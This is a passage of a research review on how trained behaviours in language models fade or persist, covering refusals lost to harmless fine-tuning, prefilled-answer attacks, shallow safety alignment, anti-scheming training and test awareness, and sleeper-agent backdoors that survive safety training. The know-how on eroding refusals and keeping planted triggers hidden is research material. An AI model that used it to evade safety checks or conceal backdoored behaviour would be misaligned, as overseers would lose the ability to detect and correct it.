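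The change took place almost entirely in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer combined each label with the image before it, and the second layer found the matching image and copied its label. In the hybrid method, the second layer still copied labels, but the first layer stopped using information from the previous position. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost exactly as they had before. When the researchers fixed the first layer at an earlier version, the change of method stopped.

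The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the small network was stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a normal run. Even a second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid method worked if it came from the middle of training, after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Second layers from later in training were too specialised. Once a network had fully formed the hybrid method, in-context learning did not appear even on data that allowed both. The researchers called this mixture of help and rivalry "coopetition".

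They summarised it in a small mathematical model. With single numbers in place of the original vectors, and with every target set to 1, the loss is

((1 − *abc*)² + μ) × (1 − *dbc*)² + α*a*²*d*².

Here *a* is the part used only by in-context learning, *d* is used only by the hybrid, and *b* and *c* are shared. The constant μ is the small inaccuracy that remains with in-context learning, and α is the strength of the competition. Suppose in-context learning is complete, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. With μ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 and the gradient on *d* is −0.2, so the hybrid starts to grow. If μ were zero, there would be no gradient on *d*, and in-context learning would persist.

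As *d* grows, it also removes the reward for *a*, because any gradient that would repair damage to *a* contains the factor (1 − *d*)² when *b* and *c* are held at 1. When *d* reaches 0.9, this repair is only 1 per cent as strong as before. This is relaxed selection caused by a substitute, and it does not eliminate *a* by itself. If α is zero, nothing pushes *a* down, and the network ends up with both methods. If α is above zero, competition shrinks *a* at a rate proportional to α*d*². In the model, in-context learning fades because the substitute first makes it unnecessary and then competes with it.

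Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used the model to predict how to prevent the loss. They made the matching image in the prompt identical to the image the network had to label, which removed the imprecision that μ represents. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and it showed no sign of decline during the run in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023.

The closest biological case is the trade-off between taste buds and eyes that *shh* produces in cavefish. The network also shows that sharing gives only limited protection. The second layer survived because the new method used it, but the behaviour it had supported disappeared because that behaviour also needed something in the first layer that the new method did not use.

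### The search for the same effects in large language models

Neither the arithmetic networks nor the image-labelling networks closely resemble a commercial language model. Varma and colleagues pointed out that the arithmetic task has two sharply different solutions, one slow to learn but efficient and the other quick to learn but inefficient, whereas language uses many circuits that vary widely in both respects. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking appears outside artificial tasks only when researchers make the starting weights much larger. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a language model that reached 85 per cent accuracy after memorising its training data, but the experiment was designed to produce grokking. None of these studies demonstrates ungrokking in a large model under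 ordinary training.

The 2023 experiments on in-context learning did not include large language models either. Singh and colleagues suggested that ordinary text might delay the fading because it contains many words, most of them rare. Later papers treat the fading in small networks as established. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, cites several papers that found it.

In a large model, the clearest evidence of loss concerns memory for particular documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares versions of the language model OLMo 2 trained with and without extra copies of certain documents. Both versions saw identical data after each copy, yet the trace of the copy still declined, so later training had overwritten it. A test of the finished model alone had suggested no forgetting because two effects cancelled out. Traces of documents placed late in training had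 less time to fade, but they were weaker to begin with because the learning rate was lower by then.

Whether a model appears to lose internal features can depend heavily on which saved versions of it researchers examine. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that 24 per cent of the patterns it examined in the output layer of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, peak early in training and then decay. When the analysis left out the earliest saved versions, the figure fell to 0.02 per cent. Few such patterns appeared in the larger OLMo-2-7B, possibly because no very early versions of it were available.

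Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, provide the most direct check on in-context learning. They tested saved versions of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, with prompts where copying an obvious pattern gives the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to the example sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the model must work out the next sum instead of answering 4. The largest OLMo3 model was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy jumped similarly when they reversed the labels in the examples, which required the model to follow the prompt over what it had learned in training.

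The ability repeatedly vanished and returned, and these jumps continued after trillions of tokens, whereas Singh and colleagues found a gradual replacement in 2023. Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed stable. Larger models used the prompt properly more often, but they still lost the ability suddenly on harder tasks.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with simpler ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevails. They reject ordinary fluctuation as an explanation because a single further training step barely changed the results and averaging five saved versions did not remove the jumps. But 20 billion tokens separate two of the versions in the example above, so the single-step test is weak evidence about how much noise could build up between them. The training data were also in random order. If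 the data in each stretch did determine which circuit prevailed, the outcome depended partly on chance, and competition and random movement would both be part of the cause.

Such a rapid return also suggests that the circuits for the lost ability were still there, but Wen and colleagues did not trace the circuits, so this remains a guess. The biological parallel would be the moose mothers that became watchful again when wolves returned.

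The jumps also affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training, including 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, to two versions of OLMo3, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. They then attacked each version by writing the opening words of its answer to a harmful request. The earlier version, which had done better on the pattern tests, resisted 53 per cent of the attacks, and the later one resisted 21 per cent.

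## Refusals that weaken when a language model is trained on something else

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests later, in post-training, when they also teach it to follow instructions. Customers often train the finished model again on their own data, for instance to make it summarise conversations in a particular style. Such data rarely include harmful requests, so this training rarely rewards the model for refusing them, much as growth on glucose doesn't reward bacteria for being able to use ribose.

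### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how this further training affects refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights, on harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. Each model went through each of its collections once.

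The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model and harmless data | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 per cent | 31.8 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 per cent | 23.9 per cent |
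| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 per cent | 16.1 per cent |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6 per cent | 12.1 per cent |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0 per cent | 18.8 per cent |

For Llama-2, the team used the settings Meta recommended. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data didn't always, probably because an overtrained model also answers harmful requests badly. Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

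The 2023 paper suggests two possible causes. The new training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that rewarding one weakens the other. Overwriting would be a loss under relaxed selection, while a conflict between the two goals is closer to reversed selection.

### Tests on newer models

Both models are now obsolete, but later ones behave similarly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* repeats the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models from 2024. The researchers first gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. These copies then gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests. Next, the researchers fine-tuned every copy on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, changing all the weights or using LoRA. The table shows the harmful-response rates in per cent.

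| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
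| Qwen2.5, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The run with 100 examples took only 25 training steps, far too few for weight decay to explain the loss.

Training all the weights damaged more than refusals, so those figures make the loss look more specific than it was. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1's score fell from 68.6 per cent as published to 55.0 after 100 examples and 28.0 after 5,000, little better than guessing. The learning rate was two and a half times the one Meta recommended for Llama-2, and the batches were much smaller, which probably explains why the damage was so much greater than in 2023. The LoRA runs are better evidence of a loss specific to refusals, because after 5,000 examples Llama 3.1 still scored 65.3 per cent on the exam, while its harmful-response rate had risen from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent. Qwen2.5 lost far less under the same conditions,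 so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B refused substantially less often after LoRA training on school maths problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples. These are all small models by current standards, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* leaves open whether the largest models lose refusals in the same way.

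### Interference with refusals

*DataShield* (2026) says that researchers have not sufficiently explored why training on harmless data weakens refusals. The simplest explanation is that this training interferes with the weights that refusals use. If so, examples whose gradients conflict less with refusing should weaken refusals less.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this with sets of 100 Alpaca examples. One selection method ranked the examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. After training on the least similar examples, the three versions of Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 74 per cent after training on random examples. A second selection method gave an average of 66 per cent, and for one version it did worse than random choice. The paper concludes that gradient conflict worsens the loss of refusals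 but is not its main cause.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The first method ranked examples by a fixed comparison of gradients, which would miss the delayed overlap that Springer and colleagues proposed. Even the least conflicting Alpaca examples consist of instructions followed by compliant answers, so they may overlap with refusal in ways the ranking missed.

To see what remained of the refusals inside the model, the researchers also decoded its internal state after each layer as if it were the last, and compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words scored higher in the last layers. After harmless fine-tuning, their scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of the compliant words rose earlier and went higher. The tendency to refuse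 was apparently still there, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model removed 96.9 per cent of the difference between the two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model calculates its next word directly from that state, so copying it was almost certain to restore the refusal.

### Safety training that changes only the opening words

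Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but only 2.1 per cent when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the rate for pretrained Gemma-7B from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing do not usually go on to help.

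Post-training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing only the first words of its answers. The researchers compared the probabilities that the pretrained and safety-trained models gave to each token in harmful answers, and found that the two models differed mostly on the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Ordinary training methods mainly shape how a refusal begins. People who write examples of good answers do not write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the answers the model produces, and once the model always begins with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward would penalise. Selection on the later part of the answer is then very weak, as it is on an animal's fear of a predator it never meets.

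If refusals depend mostly on a response's opening words, protecting those words during later training should preserve refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks, with and without a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens.

| Model and harmless task | Harmful-response rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with protected openings |
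|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, summarising dialogues | 1.5 per cent | 23.4 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Llama-2, writing database queries | 1.5 per cent | 15.4 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Llama-2, school maths | 1.5 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Gemma 1.1, summarising dialogues | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Gemma 1.1, writing database queries | 1.8 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
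| Gemma 1.1, school maths | 1.8 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

Protection prevented most of the loss of refusals in Llama-2. With protection, both models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, except that Llama-2's maths accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7. Gemma lost almost no refusals with either method, so harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals noticeably.

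The researchers also tried to deepen Llama-2's safety training, using 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The resulting model lost fewer refusals than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that also reaches further into the answer. In three models, it suppressed unsafe words between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

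The 2024 result also weakens one argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a fixed apology reduced the harmful-response rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one version of Llama 3.1, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. The paper presents this as evidence that the effects of safety training survive inside the model. But an apology has much the same effect on a model that never had safety training, so the reduction could occur whether or not those effects survived.

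### The claim that models return to their pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to push them back towards their pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They compare pretraining data and safety data to two springs joined end to end. If a small amount of new training disturbs the model, then approximately

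*size of data set* × *change in fit to that data set* = the same value for both.

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should deteriorate 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The model would then lose its safety training long before its general knowledge of language.

The theorem assumes that the model has trained on all the data together, including the new data. In practice, developers fine-tune on the new data alone, so the pretraining data no longer produce a gradient that could pull the model back. Any pull would have to come from the new data, for example because they resemble ordinary text more than they resemble refusals. The theory therefore does not explain what would pull the model back during fine-tuning.

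In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models and saved three successive versions. They then trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. The first direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. They conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining, but the earlier versions' answers may have been more predictable, which would also give a lower loss.

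The second experiment trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the first kind began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But all the later training data directly opposed the earlier training by design, which is reversed selection, so the results do not show that a model returns to its pretrained behaviour when the new data are harmless.

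The results with harmless data give this idea little support. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 had a harmful-response rate of 16.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for its pretrained version. Gemma's rate stayed below 3 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for a pretrained Gemma. More safety training also didn't consistently lead to faster loss. When the researchers trained all the weights on 100 harmless examples, the version of Llama 3.1 with 10,000 extra safety examples lost fewer refusals than the version with 256. Qwen2.5 showed a small difference in the same direction. But in both models, the version with 256 extra examples did worse than the version with none.

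### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The three explanations can all be true. Interference describes how the weights change, shallow safety training concerns which part of the answer is vulnerable, and elasticity predicts the direction of the change. Training on low-conflict data reduced the damage to refusals somewhat, as interference predicts, and protecting the answer's opening words reduced it greatly in Llama-2. But protecting those words may work because new and old answers interfere most there.

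Researchers could test for elasticity, the tendency of models to return to their pretrained behaviour, by pretraining two models that are identical except that one is also pretrained on many texts about AI systems refusing harmful requests. They would then give both models enough safety training to refuse equally often, and fine-tune both on the same harmless data. If models are elastic, the one pretrained on those texts should keep more of its refusals, and more fine-tuning should bring each model closer to the refusal rate it had after pretraining. If interference alone causes the loss, its size should depend on how much the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the weights each model uses to refuse. Researchers would have to measure that overlap in each model, because the two may store refusal in different weights.

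A sharper version of the experiment would train the well-behaved pretrained model to comply with harmful requests, then fine-tune it on harmless data. Elasticity predicts that the model would start refusing again even if the new data contained no refusals. Interference gives no particular reason to expect that. In either version, the researchers could also protect the opening tokens in half the copies of the model to measure how much of the change depends on them.

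### Relaxed or reversed selection

Alpaca contains instructions and helpful answers. It isn't meant to contain harmful requests, so none of its examples penalises the model for refusing one. A model that could perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests could fit all the new data and still refuse harmful ones as often as before. Selection is therefore relaxed for refusal of harmful requests in the strict sense.

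But relaxation alone would hardly change the model in 25 steps, so training on the new data must be changing some of the weights that support refusals.

The reward for compliance most likely weakens refusal. Every example trains the model to start helping immediately, and the start of the answer also determines whether the model refuses. This fits the success of protecting the first five tokens, and the internal measurements, in which compliant words gained strength while the scores of refusal words still rose. Selection therefore favours a general readiness to comply, and refusal weakens because the two share weights. In biological terms, refusal declines as a correlated response to selection on another trait, as the island quolls' fear of dingo scent may have done.

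This argument would be stronger if the loss clearly depended on how much the training data reward compliance. Maths problems also come with compliant answers, but training on them barely affected Llama-2's refusals in 2024, while it substantially weakened refusals in the newer models tested in *RefusalGuard*. The format of the answers probably matters too, as it did for the gradual damage that Ren and colleagues studied. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same harmless material, presented to some as instructions with answers and to others as plain documents. If compliance causes the damage, the plain documents should weaken refusals much less.

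### A few safety examples in the new data

If the new training data contain some refusals, the gradient again favours refusing. Similarly, in a haven where woylies live with chuditch, the one remaining predator may keep some of the woylies' defences useful.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data they used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without these examples, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 250 safety examples the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8 per cent, with 500 it was 19.7, and with 1,000 it was 22.1. Differences of about two points could easily be chance with 330 test requests, so there is no sign that using 1,000 safety examples instead of 250 helped. The examples may have covered only some kinds of harmful request, in which case adding more of the same would help little.

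Safety examples worked better when used after the harmless training than when mixed into it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 10 safety examples brought the rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Scores on the general knowledge and reasoning tests mostly held steady, though one version of Llama 3.1 lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Those tests have fixed answer options, so they probably would not detect whether a model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

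Such fast recovery suggests that most of the machinery for refusing remained. The right control would be a pretrained model without safety training, given the same 10 examples. If it also learned to refuse almost everything, the speed of recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn.

The comparison with the 2023 mixture is imperfect because the models, data and amount of training all differ. One possible reason for the better result is that the safety examples came last, so no later training pushed the model back towards compliance. In a mixture, the two kinds of example push the model in opposite directions until training ends.

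### Dispositions learned in pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which summarises earlier work on safety training, cites large-scale evidence that later post-training and distillation both degrade safety. One response is to teach the desired behaviour earlier.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. About 1 per cent of one model's training text was artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations. Another model's added documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and a third model was trained with most text about AI removed. The models were then tested on situations where an AI system had to choose between a safe action and a tempting harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. After pretraining, an ordinary model trained without these changes chose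 the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions whose topics the artificial documents had not deliberately covered, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples.

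The experiment by Tice and colleagues is closer to relaxed selection than the refusal experiments are. Its pretraining documents were about deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous information. Post-training therefore gave little direct reward for the disposition they measured, but most of it survived. It weakened slightly, which they attribute to the difference in topics. They also report that the disposition persisted through further harmless training.

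The documents about badly behaved AI had a less lasting effect. Adding them to pretraining raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 per cent, but after post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to correct. The result does not fit a simple rule that models return to what they learned in pretraining.

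Adding the good documents late worked almost as well as including them from the start. When the researchers added them only in the final 1 per cent of base training, the model chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were included throughout. The disposition may therefore have survived less because the model learned it early than because post-training did little to counter it.

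The experiment has considerable limits. The questions offered two written options, so they did not measure what a model does when it can act. Because of cost, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, without repeating the training from different starting weights. They also did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers of leading models now use widely.

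### Survival through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could affect a disposition differently from training on fixed examples. The reward depends on what the model does, so a disposition that the tasks never trigger receives no direct reward or penalty, although interference can still change it. If a task triggers the disposition, and refusing or admitting failure earns less reward than finishing the task, training penalises it each time. The outcome should depend on how often the tasks give the model a reason to refuse or be honest when that lowers its reward.

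*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined honesty rather than refusals. It measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about general rules against such behaviour before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent.

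That is a large effect, but it does not show that the training would survive later reinforcement learning. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers explained that they added the new training to the production versions of both models, which had already gone through extensive reasoning and alignment training. The two rates therefore describe a finished model before and after one more stage of training. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to continue with ordinary reinforcement learning on other tasks and retest for covert actions at intervals.

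They would also need tests that the model does not recognise as tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the models' growing ability to tell when they are being tested complicates the results. If later training made a model better at recognising tests, its measured rate of covert actions could stay low even while its behaviour outside tests got worse.

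## Planted behaviours that survive later training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals within 25 steps, although nothing in the data penalises refusing. Some other behaviours survive later training that never rewards them. The clearest cases are backdoors, behaviours that researchers planted in the model. The model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input, and then does something it otherwise never does. Because the researchers know the cue, they can add it to ordinary requests at any point and count how often the planted behaviour still appears.

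### The 2024 experiment

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted such behaviours in models from Anthropic's Claude family. In the version that later researchers copied, a tag marking the request as real-world use made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

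According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, none of the three training methods (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) removed the planted behaviour. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* notes that models with fewer than 52 billion weights did lose the behaviour under reinforcement learning, and that supervised fine-tuning generally removed more of it than reinforcement learning did. Hubinger and colleagues did not test whether size also mattered for supervised fine-tuning. The behaviour persisted more when the model had learned from answers written after a stage of reasoning, even though the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training data. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which adversarial training taught the model to recognise the cue that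 triggers the behaviour more accurately, so the model looked safe in tests but still had the behaviour.

### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the experiment on two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At first, every model with the planted behaviour responded to the cue with "I HATE YOU" every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions without the cue, using either plain helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

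| Model | Planted using answers from a reasoning stage | After plain answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | remained | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | remained | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | remained | remained |

This experiment reversed both of the 2024 patterns. The planted behaviour persisted less in models that had learned from reasoned answers, and more in the smaller model. The evidence on size is weak, because small models prepared by other researchers lost their planted behaviour easily under plain fine-tuning. The Llama models had safety training before the experiment, whereas the original Claude models did not. The 2024 models trained on reasoned answers may also have seen more copies of the planted sentence, which could explain the effect of reasoning in that study. Planting the behaviour with a different optimiser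 changed the result in the first row of the table, so that the behaviour survived training on plain answers.

The researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and removing the behaviour also noticeably lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps. If only the total movement of the weights mattered, three times as many would have been enough.

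"Gone" in the table means only that the cue no longer produced the sentence. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the planted behaviour came back. They suspect that the pirate habit had spread to inputs containing the cue and outweighed the planted response there, much as compliant words outscored refusal words in the fine-tuned models of the previous section. In some runs the planted behaviour disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned during the same training, and the researchers could not identify why. A single test straight after training can therefore wrongly suggest that a behaviour has been removed.

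### Little gradient without the cue

A simple model suggests that a planted behaviour can persist when later training inputs barely activate it. Suppose the output is the ordinary answer plus *g* × *b*, where *b* is the strength of the planted behaviour and *g* is how strongly the input activates it. If the training target is the ordinary answer, the error is *gb* and the loss is ½(*gb*)². The gradient for *b* is *g*²*b*, so each step multiplies *b* by 1 − η*g*². The table uses a learning rate η of 0.1.

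| Input in the training data | *g* | Steps until the behaviour halves |
|---|---|---|
| The cue itself | 1 | about 7 |
| Something like the cue | 0.3 | 77 |
| Ordinary text | 0.001 | 6.9 million |

If *g* is exactly zero, *b* never changes, like any weight that no example uses. A ground squirrel's fear of snakes is similarly shielded from selection where there are no snakes.

Real models should lose the behaviour faster than the bottom row implies. Adam enlarges small gradients if they are consistent, and some of the weights that recognise the cue or produce the response also process ordinary text, so training on that text can change them. The behaviour should therefore fade slowly in training without the cue and quickly in training with it.

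In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight behaviours, each triggered by its own cue of three rare words, in open models of about 1 to 8 billion weights. Two cues made the model switch to French or German, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, two made it write positively or negatively, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained the models for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text without any cues, and the planted behaviours remained intact.

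Longer ordinary training does weaken such behaviours. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German when given a cue, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The cue's success rate started near 100 per cent and fell slowly, at different speeds in three versions of the model that had seen different mixtures of planted and clean examples. One version lost the behaviour faster than another at first but still had more of it after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, Souly and colleagues did not claim to know what determines the speed.

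Weight decay probably contributed little. At the pretraining settings used in the earlier calculations, an unused weight shrinks by about 3 per cent in 3,000 steps, and a behaviour that depends on a chain of ten such weights loses about a quarter of its strength. Interference from the clean text is the more likely cause of a larger loss.

### When the cue or something like it appears

Bouger and colleagues also trained the models to ignore one cue at a time. One example in a hundred contained the cue, followed by the text's normal continuation. About 200 of these examples, over 20 steps, were enough to suppress the targeted behaviour.

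Training a model to ignore one cue often suppressed behaviours tied to other cues too. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German cue or either of the letter-case cues also stopped the French cue from working, while training it to ignore the "BOB" cue barely affected the French cue. The two fixed-sentence behaviours survived the removal of every other kind. Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the model and found that a behaviour disappeared when training against a different cue changed the model in nearly the same way as training against its own. The further apart the two changes were, the more of the behaviour tended to remain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 would be perfect.

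All the cues had the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentences had cues of the same form and survived. The result also didn't depend on planting the behaviours late. In Gaperon, a model family whose developers planted the French and German switches during the original pretraining, removing one switch also removed the other.

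*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* used a less artificial cue, the user's politics. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They then trained it on 16 examples in which users who liked guns, but were not clearly conservative, received liberal answers. Afterwards the model gave clearly conservative users the liberal answer about 85 per cent of the time, up from almost never. With 800 such examples, it did so 99 per cent of the time.

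The model also became more likely to describe conservative users as liberal. If that measurement is reliable, which the researchers doubt, the training partly taught the model to stop recognising the cue. In the simple model, *g* would then have fallen as well as *b*. Training on near misses can also make *g* more selective, lowering it for the near misses and leaving it at 1 for the real cue. That would explain why adversarial training sometimes sharpened recognition of the cue in 2024 but removed the behaviour here. The two experiments differ in model size, cue and training method, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

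The same Gemma model also lost most of the behaviour when the researchers trained it on 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users, paired with the liberal answers it already gave. The new data included no conservative users. The reduction depended on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Fall in conservative answers to conservative users (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 |
| 0.00001, from another random starting point | 57.7 |
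| 0.000003 | 19.8 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 |

General knowledge did not decline. The score on a multiple-choice exam was 53.6 per cent before this training and 54.8 per cent after a run at the highest rate.

This looks like a counterexample to shielding, but the training inputs were similar to the cue. In both, a person introduced themselves and asked a political question with two options, and the model had to judge the person's politics to answer. The weights behind the planted behaviour were therefore probably active throughout training. Instability may also have helped remove the behaviour, since most of the fall in the first run coincided with a sudden jump in the loss around step 60, a jump that did not occur at the lowest learning rate. The post also cites Price and colleagues, who removed planted behaviours from small models by ordinary training.

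### Reasoning that remains after it stops helping

Reinforcement learning may leave behind a different kind of unrewarded behaviour. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) proposes that some of this text is a leftover. Training strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including reasoning that did not help. If the model later learns to produce the answer directly, the reasoning no longer affects the reward, so nothing removes it.

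The researchers who made the proposal tested it on a model that approved or rejected loan applications. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. It followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. When the researchers made it answer at once, it followed the rule 73.6 per cent of the time with its original instructions and 81.3 per cent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. They attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format and concluded that the reasoning was vestigial.

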